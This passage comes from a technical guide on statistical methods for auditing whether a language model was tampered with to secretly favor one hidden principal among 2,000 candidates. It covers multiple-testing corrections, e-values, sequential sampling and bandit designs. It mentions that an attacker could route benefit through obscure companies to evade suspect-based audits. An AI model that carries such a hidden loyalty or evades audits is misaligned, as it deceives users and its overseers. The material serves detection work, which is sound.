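The methods described so far treat the 2,000 candidates as unrelated, but many names on a real list are related. A state appears alongside its ruling party and that party's leader, and a company alongside its founder and its main product. If somebody trained a model to serve the founder, the model would probably favor the company too, because what helps one usually helps the other. The auditor might then flag several names because of a single loyalty.

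It can also be hard to tell which of the related names the model favors. Abeliuk and colleagues similarly note that a user's name can signal gender, ethnicity and class at once, and they advise treating any effect of the name as a response to all of these signals together. To tell whether the model favors a founder or the company, the auditor can write scenarios in which their interests conflict. For example, if the board wants to remove the founder, a model loyal to the founder should give different advice from a model loyal to the company.

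### Errors that candidates share

Chance can also make several candidates look favored together. If the auditor happens to write mostly software scenarios, and the model tends to pick software companies for software work, all of those companies will look favored. Several flags in one industry may therefore result from the same chance imbalance in the scenarios, though they can easily be mistaken for independent confirmations.

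Comparing every candidate with the same rival has the same effect. Suppose the auditor uses one set of replies about a control company, equal in size to each candidate's set, and let V be the variance of each set's average score. A candidate's measured effect is its average minus the control's, which has a variance of 2V. Any two effects share the control's error, so their covariance is V and their correlation is V/2V, or 0.5. If the control has ten times as many replies, the variance of its average drops to V/10 and the correlation falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

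The Bonferroni correction still works when results are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary because the false alarms cluster in fewer audits. In *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Wang (2026) plan to compare seven languages with a single English condition, which makes the comparisons correlated. They plan to resample their data in a way that preserves these correlations and set the threshold from the largest test statistic.

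An auditor could do this by drawing scenarios at random with replacement, keeping all candidates' replies to a scenario together. The auditor subtracts each candidate's original average effect, so that no candidate is favored in the resampled data, and records the highest z-value on the list. After thousands of repetitions, the auditor sets the threshold at the value that the highest z-value exceeded in 5% of them. If all 2,000 candidates had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the threshold would be about 3.66 instead of Bonferroni's 4.06, and the auditor would need about 15% fewer replies. Giving the control ten times as many replies helps more, because it cuts the variance of every measured effect from 2V to 1.1V.

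### Testing groups before their members

In hierarchical testing, the auditor tests each group first, then tests the members of only the flagged groups. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (Lynch and Guo, 2016) describes how brain-imaging researchers test whole regions of the brain, then examine individual points only in the significant regions. Yekutieli (2008) developed a general version for any number of levels in *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology*. This version applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the top level, then separately to the members of each flagged group, and so on down.

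An auditor looking for one principal can follow the same steps with the Bonferroni correction. Suppose the 2,000 candidates form 100 groups of 20, each group consisting of people and organizations linked to one state. The auditor allots half of the 5% error rate to each stage and collects enough replies for 90% power at each, so a favored candidate passes both stages about 81% of the time.

Pooling works very well if a loyalty to a state raises all 20 members of its group by 10 points. The auditor needs 567 replies per group, or about 28 per member, so the first stage takes 56,700 replies for all 100 groups. Testing the 20 members of the flagged group takes another 464 replies per member. The total is about 66,000, compared with 1.2 million for testing every candidate separately.

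In the running example, however, the model favors only one candidate. A 10-point effect on one member of a group of 20 raises the group's average by half a point, and detecting an effect one-twentieth as large takes 400 times as many replies.

| Members with a 10-point effect | Average effect in the group | Replies needed to test all 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | 57,000 |
| 10 | 5 points | 227,000 |
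| 5 | 2.5 points | 907,000 |
| 4 | 2 points | 1.4 million |
| 1 | 0.5 points | 22.7 million |

Pooling therefore saves replies only if at least five of the 20 members share the effect. With 600 replies per candidate, the auditor would catch the principal 80% of the time by testing candidates separately, but would flag the principal's group only about 1% of the time by pooling.

Effects can also cancel when they are averaged. If a model favors a country's president by 10 points and disfavors the opposition leader by 10 points, the average effect is zero, and a test of that average can't reveal the loyalty, however many replies are collected. This could easily happen with politicians, since a model can help one partly by criticizing the other.

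The auditor can avoid both problems by combining the members' p-values instead of averaging their scores. Benjamini and Cohen (2016), in *Weighted false discovery rate controlling procedures for clinical trials*, did this for a Crohn's disease drug trial with one primary outcome and 50 secondary ones. They sorted the 50 secondary p-values, multiplied the smallest by 50/1, the next by 50/2 and so on, and used the smallest product as the p-value of the whole group. The second-smallest p-value, 0.0000629, gave the smallest product, 0.0016. The drug had failed on its primary outcome, but the group of secondary outcomes passed, and they then flagged 12 of them. A similar procedure without the group stage flagged 10.

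This method doesn't dilute a single strong effect, but it doesn't reduce the number of replies needed to detect one either. With 100 groups of 20, a lone favored candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.05/100/20, or 0.000025, to get its group flagged, which is the same as the Bonferroni threshold for the whole list.

The second stage needs new data. Suppose the auditor picks the group containing the candidate with the smallest p-value and then corrects only for that group's 20 members, using a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Even if the model favors nobody, the smallest of 2,000 independent p-values will be below 0.0025 over 99% of the time. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) corrects for this by adjusting the testing level inside the selected groups. Fresh replies avoid the problem because they weren't used to choose the group. They should come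 from new scenarios, since replies to the old ones would repeat whatever quirks made the group look favored.

Lynch and Guo note that Yekutieli proved his error bound only for independent p-values. A group average includes its members' replies, so testing the group and its members on the same replies gives dependent p-values. Using new data for the members also helps with this problem. Lynch and Guo developed alternative methods that allow some kinds of dependence.

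How well grouping works depends on whether the groups match the real effects. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, tested 3,265 diseases for links to one genetic variant. They found one link with Yekutieli's method and 24 with their own, which doesn't work from the top down. The links were spread over ten classes of disease, so few classes stood out as a whole. In simulations where all the affected diseases belonged to one branch, Yekutieli's method did better.

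An auditor can't be sure which case applies. A loyalty to a state might extend to its officials and companies, while a loyalty to one executive might not extend to anyone else in the industry. Some candidates also fit several groups, as Elon Musk could fit with xAI, Tesla or US politics, but in the trees that Lynch and Guo study, each hypothesis has at most one parent. Since pooling takes little testing when it works, an auditor could run a group test first and still test every candidate separately, splitting the allowed error rate between the two.

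Related names also complicate the false discovery rate. Suppose an auditor correctly flags a state, its ruling party, the party's leader, a company and the company's founder, and wrongly flags an unrelated senator. One flag in six is false. If the auditor then reports only the most specific names, the list shrinks to the leader, the founder and the senator, and one in three is false. Katsevich and colleagues therefore estimate the share of false alarms using the number of names left after trimming. They proved that this controls the false discovery rate of the trimmed list when the p-values are positively dependent and the names form a tree.

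### Giving likelier principals more of the error budget

Some candidates are more plausible than others. A senior executive at the company that trained the model has a motive and access to the training systems, while a provincial retailer probably has neither. In weighted testing, the auditor sets looser significance thresholds for the more plausible candidates and slightly stricter ones for the rest.

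Each candidate gets a weight w, and the auditor flags it if its p-value is at most w × 0.05/2,000. The weights must average 1 so that the thresholds still add up to 5%. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Roeder and Wasserman, 2010) explains that any non-negative weights with this average are valid. A bad choice of weights reduces power but doesn't increase false alarms. The auditor must choose the weights before seeing the replies, because otherwise the largest weights could go to candidates that got low p-values by chance.

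Banerjee's list had about 25 high-priority principals. The table shows the test's power in the running example, with 600 replies per candidate, if the auditor reserves part of the error budget for 25 priority candidates and divides the rest equally among the other 1,975.

| Budget for the 25 priority candidates | Power if the principal is one of them | Power if it is anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% (equal weights) | 80% | 80% |
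| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 96% | 75% |
| 90% | 98% | 63% |
| 100% | 98% | 0% |

Giving the priority candidates 10% of the budget raises their power by 11 points and lowers the others' power by less than one point. This is worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that the principal is among the 25. Roeder and Wasserman found the same pattern more generally, and they recommend a few large weights with the rest close to 1, because a right guess raises power a lot and a wrong guess lowers it very little.

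Weighting parties by suspicion may miss a principal nobody suspected. Whoever tampered with the model might be acting for someone else, and an attacker who knows how auditors rank suspects could route the benefit through an obscure company. These are good reasons not to use the last row of the table, where the auditor tests only the suspects. They are much weaker reasons to avoid the second row, where an unexpected principal is almost as easy to catch as with equal weights.

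Weighting also flags some candidates on weaker evidence than others, which could seem unfair to a politician whom the auditor already distrusts. With 10% of the budget, the difference is small, since a priority candidate needs 344 wins out of 600 and anyone else needs 350. An auditor who plans to publish names could use weights to decide whom to investigate, then apply the same standard of evidence to everyone before making an accusation.

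### Detecting favoritism without identifying the principal

With a global test, the auditor checks only whether the model favors anyone on the list. The null hypothesis is that it favors nobody. The simplest one uses the maximum statistic, the highest z-value among all the candidates. If this exceeds 4.06, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis, and the candidate with that z-value is the obvious suspect.

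The maximum can miss a weak loyalty that is spread over many candidates. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) gives the example of a bioweapon attack that slightly raises the rate of a symptom in a few places. More places than expected look somewhat unusual, though none is alarming on its own. The paper's method, higher criticism, builds on a story the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5.

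For m candidates and a p-value threshold t, chance should put about mt candidates below the threshold. The auditor calculates how far the actual count exceeds this, in standard deviations:

score(t) = (number of candidates with p ≤ t − mt)/√(mt(1 − t))

The higher criticism statistic is the highest score over a range of thresholds. Trying many thresholds makes a high score by chance more likely, so the statistic needs a higher cutoff than a single score would. Very small p-values make it erratic, and Donoho and Jin often recommend leaving out those below 1/m. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulated 5% cutoffs for this version of 3.17 for 1,000 tests and 3.22 for 5,000, so about 3.2 is right for 2,000.

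Suppose a loyalty to a state raises 40 related candidates by 4 points each, and the auditor has 600 independent replies per candidate. These are the average results:

| p-value threshold | Candidates below it by chance | Candidates below it in this audit | Of these, really favored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 123 | 25 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 20 | 34 | 14 | 3.1 |
| 0.2% | 4 | 11 | 7 | 3.5 |

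The score at the 0.2% threshold is above the cutoff, so the auditor would typically conclude that the model favors someone. But only about seven of the 11 leading candidates are really favored, and the auditor can't tell which seven. The other 33 favored candidates are further down the list. About half the time, none of the 40 favored candidates would pass the Bonferroni threshold.

Donoho and Jin worked out when this happens on very long lists. Let the number of favored candidates be m^(1 − β), so that a higher β means they are rarer, and let each have an average z-value of √(2r log m), where log is the natural logarithm and a higher r means a stronger effect. Detection is possible if r is greater than

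- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Identifying the individual favored candidates requires r to be greater than β, which is a higher threshold than the detection limit. Between the two limits, an auditor can learn that the model favors someone but can't reliably say whom. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the detection limit, even if the auditor doesn't know how many candidates are favored or by how much. The maximum statistic does equally well when β is above 3/4 but misses some detectable cases when β is lower. On a list of 2,000, β = 3/4 corresponds to about seven favored candidates.

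These limits are too optimistic for a list of ordinary length. For 40 favored candidates out of 2,000 with 600 replies each, the formula gives a detection limit of about 1 point, but effects that small would barely change any score. Donoho and Jin calculated that for one weak effect just above the limit, even ten billion tests would not be enough for reliable detection.

The gap between detection and identification closes as β approaches 1, where the model favors only one candidate. Higher criticism therefore offers almost nothing in the running example. About 20 names are expected to fall below the 1% threshold by chance, and the principal adds one more, which raises the score by about 0.2. If the auditor keeps the smallest p-values in the calculation, the cutoff rises to about 4.75, and a lone candidate needs a p-value below about 0.00002 to reach it, which is slightly stricter than Bonferroni.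 Global tests are mainly useful for detecting a loyalty that affects many names, as it might if it spread from one politician to similar ones.

Ordinary preferences also trigger them very easily. In the earlier example where unfavored candidates' true shares had a spread of 3 points, about 280 of the 2,000 passed a 1% test with 1,000 replies each. The score would be about 58, which would show only that the model likes some names better than others. The auditor should therefore calculate the p-values from differences between the suspect model and a reference model, or use an empirical null. Donoho and Jin used an empirical null on two cancer datasets, rescaling the z-values by their own mean and standard deviation before applying higher criticism.

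Correlation can cause a false alarm even if the model has no preferences. When all candidates share a control company and have a correlation of 0.5, chance variation in the control's replies will put about 100 or more candidates below the 1% threshold in one audit out of 20. A count of 100 gives a score of 18, well above the cutoff of 3.2 for independent tests. The auditor can prevent this by resampling whole scenarios to set the cutoff, as with the maximum statistic.

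A positive result that survives these checks justifies further work, but not an accusation. The auditor could ask the developer to search the training data and records for tampering, and advise against using the model for sensitive decisions in the meantime. The auditor could also send more queries about the leading candidates, or look for something they have in common. If seven of the top 11 have ties to the same state, it's worth testing everyone on the list with ties to that state as a group, using new scenarios and fresh replies.

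## Concentrating queries on suspicious candidates

After 150 replies per candidate, about half of the unfavored candidates in the running example have won no more than half of their contests. The favored candidate has less than a 1% chance of doing that badly. An auditor who collects 600 replies for every candidate still gathers another 450 for each of these thousand or so, nearly half a million replies in total.

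A p-value has its usual meaning only if the auditor fixed the number of replies in advance. This condition fails if the auditor watches the results, keeps querying suspicious candidates, and flags one as soon as its p-value falls below 0.05. An unfavored candidate's share drifts up and down as replies accumulate, and an auditor who can stop at any moment will tend to stop when it is high.

In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) measured how often repeated testing produces false alarms. They simulated people choosing between two fictional politicians, much as the model chooses between two bids, and made every choice a coin toss. They tested whether a politician's home region affected the choices, repeating the test after every ten people from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of the simulations, the p-value fell below 0.05 at some point.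 At that rate, an auditor with 2,000 candidates would get about 700 false alarms, instead of the 100 expected from testing each candidate once.

Looking at the data less often lowers the false alarm rate, but not enough. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks raise a 5% false alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. This correction requires the auditor to plan the number of looks beforehand. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that someone who keeps collecting data until a typical p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with certainty.

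### Screening, then confirming on fresh replies

The simplest valid design has two stages. The auditor collects 150 replies for every candidate, keeps the 200 candidates with the highest shares, and tests only those candidates on new replies.

Screening takes 300,000 replies. A candidate needs a share of about 55.2% to reach the top tenth, and the favored candidate does so about 88% of the time. In the second stage, the auditor corrects for 200 tests rather than 2,000, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/200, or 0.00025, and z_α is 3.48. For 90% power, each remaining candidate needs (3.48 + 1.28)² × 0.25/0.01, or about 567 replies, for a total of 113,400. The whole audit takes about 413,000 replies and detects the favored candidate 0.88 × 0.90, or 79%, of the time. Equal allocation takes 1.2 million replies for almost the same power.

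As with testing groups before their members, the looser threshold is valid only because the second stage uses fresh replies. If the auditor tested the survivors on the screening replies instead, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 39%.

The auditor can include the screening replies in the final test by using the stricter threshold for the full list, 0.000025. Each survivor then has 717 replies. An unfavored candidate can't pass this test more often than if the auditor had collected 717 replies for everyone, so the family-wise error rate stays below 5%. Power rises slightly, to about 82%, but testing on fresh replies to new scenarios is still safer.

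### The winner's curse

Screening also overstates how strongly the model favors the leading candidates. With 150 replies each, the highest-scoring unfavored candidate will typically have a share of about 64%, which is higher than the favored candidate's true share. The unfavored candidates that survive screening will average about 57%, but on fresh replies they should all fall to about 50%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) explains that the winner's score tends to be too high, especially when there are many close competitors. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the error. If an unfavored candidate comes first with 64%, its score is 14 points above its own true share but only 4 points above the best candidate's true share. An auditor deciding whether to accuse that candidate should care about the 14-point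 error.

The curse also affects candidates that the model does favor. Suppose a candidate's true share is 55% and the auditor uses the Bonferroni test with 600 replies, which requires a share of about 58.3%. The candidate will usually fail, but when it passes, its measured share will average about 59%, so the auditor will think the favoritism is nearly twice its real size.

An auditor can avoid this by collecting another batch of replies after flagging a candidate and estimating the effect from that batch alone. Other corrections don't need new data. The "zoom" correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* makes little difference when the winner is far ahead. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding randomness to the selection. When queries are cheap, another batch is simpler and requires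 fewer assumptions.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An auditor who checks the results after every reply needs a measure of evidence that stays valid however often they check. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such measures as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the auditor starts with $1 for each candidate and, before every contest, bets 20% of the current amount at even odds that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the model doesn't favor the candidate, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, which is 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money. If the model picks the candidate 60% of the time, the average multiplier is 1.04, and the money tends to grow.

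The amount of money is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. With these bets, it also equals the likelihood ratio for a 60% share against a 50% share.

An auditor can't beat a fair game by choosing when to quit, so the average remains at most $1 under any stopping rule. An unfavored candidate therefore has at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of *ever* reaching $40,000. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds because otherwise the auditor could quit on reaching $40,000 and average more than $1. Over 2,000 candidates, the chance that any unfavored one ever reaches $40,000 is at most 2,000/40,000, or 5%, however often the auditor looks.

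### Flagging several candidates with e-BH

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. In their e-BH procedure, the auditor sorts the m e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

m/(kα)

The auditor then flags the top k candidates. With 2,000 candidates and α = 0.05, flagging one candidate requires an e-value of at least 40,000, flagging two requires at least 20,000 each, and flagging three requires at least 13,333 each. If the three highest e-values are 25,000, 22,000 and 15,000, and the rest are small, the auditor flags all three, even though 25,000 would not be enough to flag one candidate alone.

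This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α even if the e-values depend on one another. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents the short proof. When the auditor flags k candidates, each false alarm adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value is at least m/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/m times that e-value. An unfavored candidate's e-value averages at most 1, so each of the m candidates adds at most α/m on average, and together they add at most α. The averages can be summed whether or not the e-values are independent. With p-values, the auditor would need the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

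Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often give more power when their assumptions hold. With 600 replies per candidate, an auditor who flags a candidate when its e-value reaches 40,000 detects the favored candidate only about 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the Bonferroni test. E-values allow the auditor to stop early, and they save replies only if the auditor does so.

### Dropping candidates whose e-values collapse

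The number of replies needed depends on how quickly the money grows, which is easiest to calculate with logarithms. For the favored candidate, the natural logarithm of the e-value rises by an average of

0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per reply. The logarithm of 40,000 is about 10.6, so the favored candidate takes about 10.6/0.0201, or 526, replies on average to get there. For an unfavored candidate, the logarithm falls by about 0.0204 per reply. Its e-value therefore usually shrinks, even though the average over all unfavored candidates stays at 1 because a few get very lucky.

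The auditor can stop querying any candidate whose e-value falls below 0.1, which takes about 113 replies on average for an unfavored candidate. This rule will sometimes eliminate the favored candidate by mistake, but Ville's inequality also limits that risk. If the model picks a candidate 60% of the time, the inverse of that candidate's e-value behaves like a fair game, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, which is when the e-value reaches 0.1.

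The unfavored candidates need about 226,000 replies in all, and the favored one adds a few hundred. The total is about 230,000 after allowing for e-values that overshoot their limits. This gives at least 90% power, whereas equal allocation would need about 1.4 million replies to do the same. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) shows that e-BH still controls the false discovery rate when sampling stops at different times for different candidates, as long as each e-value would remain valid for someone who could see all the candidates' data.

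There isn't much room to do better. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on the number of replies needed by any method that controls the false discovery rate at every moment and finds all the real effects with a stated probability. For the running example, the limit is about 134,000 replies at 90% power and a false discovery rate of 5%. Nearly all of these go to unfavored candidates, at about 67 replies each, because even the best method needs some evidence before it can stop testing a candidate.

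### Successive halving

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts and has to decide which to play next. In an audit, each candidate is an arm, each reply is one play, and the payout is 1 if the model picks the candidate and 0 if it doesn't.

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced successive halving for finding the best arm within a fixed budget:

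1. Divide the budget equally among log₂ m rounds, rounded up, where m is the number of arms.
2. In each round, divide that round's budget equally among the remaining arms.
3. Drop the half with the lowest scores, and repeat until one arm is left.

Testing 2,000 candidates takes 11 rounds. A budget of 660,000 replies allows 60,000 per round, so each candidate gets 30 replies in the first round, 60 in the second and 120 in the third. In the last round, the two finalists get 30,000 each. If only the current round's replies are used to decide who stays, the favored candidate wins about 80% of the time, and almost all the risk of eliminating it is in the first three rounds.

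The chance of picking the wrong arm falls exponentially as the budget grows, at a rate that depends on how hard the problem is. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) measures this difficulty by adding up 1/Δ² over all the inferior arms, where Δ is an arm's distance from the best. In the running example, the sum is about 200,000. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) describes successive halving as almost optimal for the fixed-budget problem, but that refers to performance across many kinds of problems, including ones where several arms are nearly tied. In the running example, the last rounds use far more replies than they need.

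Successive halving always produces a winner, even if the model favors nobody, so the auditor has to test the winner on fresh replies. With only one candidate left, this test can use the ordinary 5% significance threshold, and even 2,000 extra replies add little to the total. If the model has two principals, however, the method will eliminate at least one of them.

An auditor who doesn't know how many queries to budget can start small and double the budget after each failure. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) points out that this uses at most about twice as many queries as choosing the right budget at the start. In an audit, an attempt would fail if the winner didn't pass its confirmation test, so the auditor would have to divide the 5% error rate among the attempts.

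### Distilled sensing

*Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) uses a fixed cutoff instead of ranking the candidates. In each round, the auditor measures every remaining candidate and keeps those that score above the average expected under the null hypothesis (50% in the running example). About half of the unfavored candidates drop out each time. The budget shrinks by less than half each round, so each survivor gets more replies than before.

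Haupt and colleagues recommend five rounds for a list of this length. Suppose the auditor collects 48 replies per candidate in the first round, then 72, 108 and 162, and breaks ties at random. About 125 candidates remain, and the auditor tests them on 600 fresh replies each with a Bonferroni correction. This design has 80% power and uses about 338,000 replies in total. Successive halving uses about twice as many because it collects 60,000 replies in each of the late rounds.

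The theoretical gain is larger on very long lists. Without adaptive sampling, an auditor who collects a fixed number of replies per candidate can reliably identify the favored candidates only if the effect grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Haupt and colleagues proved that with distilled sensing, an effect that grows arbitrarily slowly is enough. To detect only that the model favors *someone*, the effect just has to exceed a constant. In *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012), Castro showed that no adaptive method can do much better at detection.

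These proofs assume normally distributed noise, effects in a known direction and a number of favored candidates that grows with the list. They don't strictly cover one principal among 2,000, although the calculation above shows that the method works there too. Distilled sensing also needs the right cutoff. If unfavored candidates beat their rivals 52% of the time, perhaps because the auditor chose slightly less popular rivals, about 350 of them would reach the last round instead of 125, and the total would rise to about 560,000 replies. Successive halving avoids this problem because it compares the candidates with one another.

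### Jamieson and Jain's bandit test

Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, combined a bandit method with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They use confidence intervals wide enough to remain valid at every moment, not just at one planned sample size. After each reply, the auditor does two things:

- Query the candidate whose interval has the highest upper end, ignoring any already flagged.
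- Calculate p-values from the same kind of interval and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to decide whom to flag.

A candidate can have a high upper end because it has done well or because the auditor has few replies for it. The method therefore uses most of its replies on strong suspects but occasionally returns to neglected candidates. It doesn't permanently drop any candidate, and the auditor doesn't need to guess the effect size.

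If the real effects are all of size Δ or more, the method needs a number of replies roughly proportional to m/Δ² to find most of them. Equal allocation needs a number proportional to (m/Δ²) × log(m/k), where k is the number of real effects. In simulations, the method needed at most about a third as many samples as equal allocation. A rough calculation for the running example, using the intervals from those simulations, gives about 160 replies for each unfavored candidate and 1,000 for the favored one, or about 320,000 in total.

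Jamieson and Jain assume that replies are independent and that the auditor knows the average score under the null hypothesis. Their proof also requires independent p-values for the unfavored candidates. To guarantee a 5% false discovery rate, the proof requires running Benjamini–Hochberg at about 0.12%, but they recommend using 5% because they believe the gap is mostly an artifact of the proof. An auditor who wants a firm guarantee can replace the p-values with e-values and Benjamini–Hochberg with e-BH. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) shows that e-BH controls the false discovery rate under any rule for choosing the next query and any dependence between candidates.

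Lin and colleagues developed a sampling rule for this e-value version. The auditor calculates the average growth per reply of each unflagged candidate's log e-value, adds random noise that shrinks as replies accumulate, and queries the candidate with the highest result. They tested the rule on streams of text, about a fifth of which carried a hidden watermark. The rule found more of the watermarked streams than equal allocation. Always querying the stream with the largest e-value worked better at first because it quickly found the obvious cases, but it fell behind on the harder ones.

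None of these methods can prove that the model favors nobody else. Jamieson and Jain point out that a candidate's true average might be so close to the null value that no feasible amount of data would reveal the difference. The auditor can only say that any remaining effect is probably smaller than some limit.

### If the loyalty is weaker than expected

All the budgets so far assume the auditor knows that the model picks the favored candidate 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if the auditor plans for 60% but the true share is 55%. It leaves out Jamieson and Jain's method because that has no planned stopping point.

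| Design | Total replies | Power at 60% | Power at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.2 million | 80% | 5% |
| Screening and confirmation | 413,000 | 79% | 6% |
| Distilled sensing | 338,000 | 80% | 8% |
| E-values with dropping | 230,000 | At least 90% | 17% |
| Successive halving and confirmation | 662,000 | 80% | 44% |

Successive halving does best here because its late rounds collect thousands of replies for a weakly favored candidate that survives the first few rounds. The confirmation test has to correct for only one comparison.

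The e-value design does poorly because the bets are too large. Betting 20% of the money each time is profitable only if the candidate wins more than about 55.03% of its contests. At 55%, the e-value doesn't tend to grow and usually falls below 0.1 before it reaches 40,000, so collecting more replies wouldn't help.

With bets of 10%, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9. A candidate with a true share of 55% reaches 40,000 after about 2,100 replies on average. But unfavored candidates take about 460 replies to fall below 0.1, so the total rises to about 920,000 replies. Equal allocation would need 4.8 million replies for 80% power. If the true share is 60%, the smaller bets still work, but the favored candidate takes about 700 replies instead of 526.

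Overestimating the effect can therefore make the auditor miss the principal, while underestimating it only means the test needs more replies. The auditor should choose bets that suit the smallest effect worth catching. Lin and colleagues also describe adjusting the bets during the test, using an estimate of the effect from the candidate's earlier replies. The test remains valid because the auditor sets each bet before seeing the reply it applies to, but learning the right bet size takes some extra replies.

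### If replies share a scenario

E-values stay valid when the auditor checks the data repeatedly, but not when the auditor treats related replies as separate bets. Suppose the auditor collects ten replies in a row to each scenario, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. An unfavored candidate that happens to do well in one scenario wins several bets in a row for the same reason. Each bet is fair on its own, but the product of the ten multipliers averages about 1.19 instead of 1. With the original 20% bets, the auditor would get about five false alarms across the list, instead of at most 0.05 on average.

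The solution is to make one bet per scenario. For example, the auditor can send each scenario twice, once with each order of the names. The auditor multiplies the e-value by 1.35 if the model picks the candidate both times and by 0.65 if it picks the rival both times. If the two replies differ, the e-value stays the same. With the same correlation of 0.1, the favored candidate needs about 296 scenarios, or 591 replies, on average. The whole audit takes about 255,000 replies, only slightly more than with independent replies.

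Molitor and colleagues offer a more general method that converts an ordinary regression estimate and its standard error into an e-value. The standard error accounts for each person in their experiments making several choices, and an auditor could treat scenarios the same way. The method is approximate and becomes more accurate with more scenarios, so it is less suitable for dropping candidates after only a few dozen scenarios.

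One candidate's result in a scenario can also help predict another's. Suppose a software company has just won easily in scenario 40, and a similar company has only reached scenario 39. The auditor can guess that the second company will also do well in scenario 40. An auditor who queries companies when their next scenario looks favorable and stops when it looks unfavorable could push an unfavored company's average e-value above 1.

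*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) identifies this problem and a condition that prevents it. Given the current request, earlier requests and replies must provide no further information about the next reply. The auditor can satisfy this condition by putting each new scenario to all the remaining candidates in the same round. Bandit methods query some candidates more often than others, so an auditor using them should draw a scenario at random from a large pool for each query. The condition also rules out testing a model that remembers earlier conversations.

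### If the principal has an unlucky start

Screening eliminates the favored candidate about 12% of the time, and dropping candidates when their e-value falls to 0.1 eliminates it at most 10% of the time. Lowering the e-value limit to 0.01 reduces the risk to at most 1%, but unfavored candidates then take twice as long to drop out, and the total rises to about 450,000 replies. Equal allocation would need about 2 million replies for 99% power.

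An auditor with replies left over can resume testing a dropped candidate from where the test stopped, because the candidate's e-value is still valid. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) applies a similar idea to successive halving. Eliminated arms get no further samples, but one can still be chosen at the end if the survivors turn out to be worse.

The auditor should also put the scenarios in random order. If the first 50 are all about software, the auditor could drop a favored catering company before testing it in a scenario where the model would help it. Equal allocation would be less vulnerable to this, because the auditor eventually tests every candidate in every scenario.

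### If the model changes during the audit

AI companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Suppose an update introduces a loyalty after the auditor using e-values has collected 150 replies about each remaining candidate. By then, the auditor will have dropped about three-quarters of the unfavored candidates, probably including the new principal. If so, the auditor would have no replies about that candidate from the updated model.

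If the model is updated during the test but both versions pick an unfavored candidate 50% of the time, every bet is still fair and the e-value remains valid. A high e-value is then evidence that at least one version favored the candidate, though not necessarily the current one. But if the update changes the model's ordinary preferences, the auditor's baseline from the old version may be wrong, and a candidate could look favored because its ordinary treatment has improved.

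Jamieson and Jain assume that each candidate's average score stays the same throughout. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption about the model in their adaptive method in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. An auditor should therefore ask the company for access to a fixed version of the model. If that isn't possible, the auditor can repeat a small set of requests every day and check whether the replies change. After a change, the safest course is to bring back the dropped candidates and restart all the e-values at 1.

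## Suspects proposed during the audit

The methods so far start from a list of candidates that the auditor wrote before seeing any replies. Many audits have no such list. An investigator, either a person or another AI model, might chat with the model, notice that it seems oddly warm about a senator, ask more questions about the senator, and then either report the suspicion or drop it and follow another. This search can find a principal that nobody thought to list, but its false alarms are harder to control because nobody knows how many suspects the investigator considered.

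### AuditBench's investigator agent

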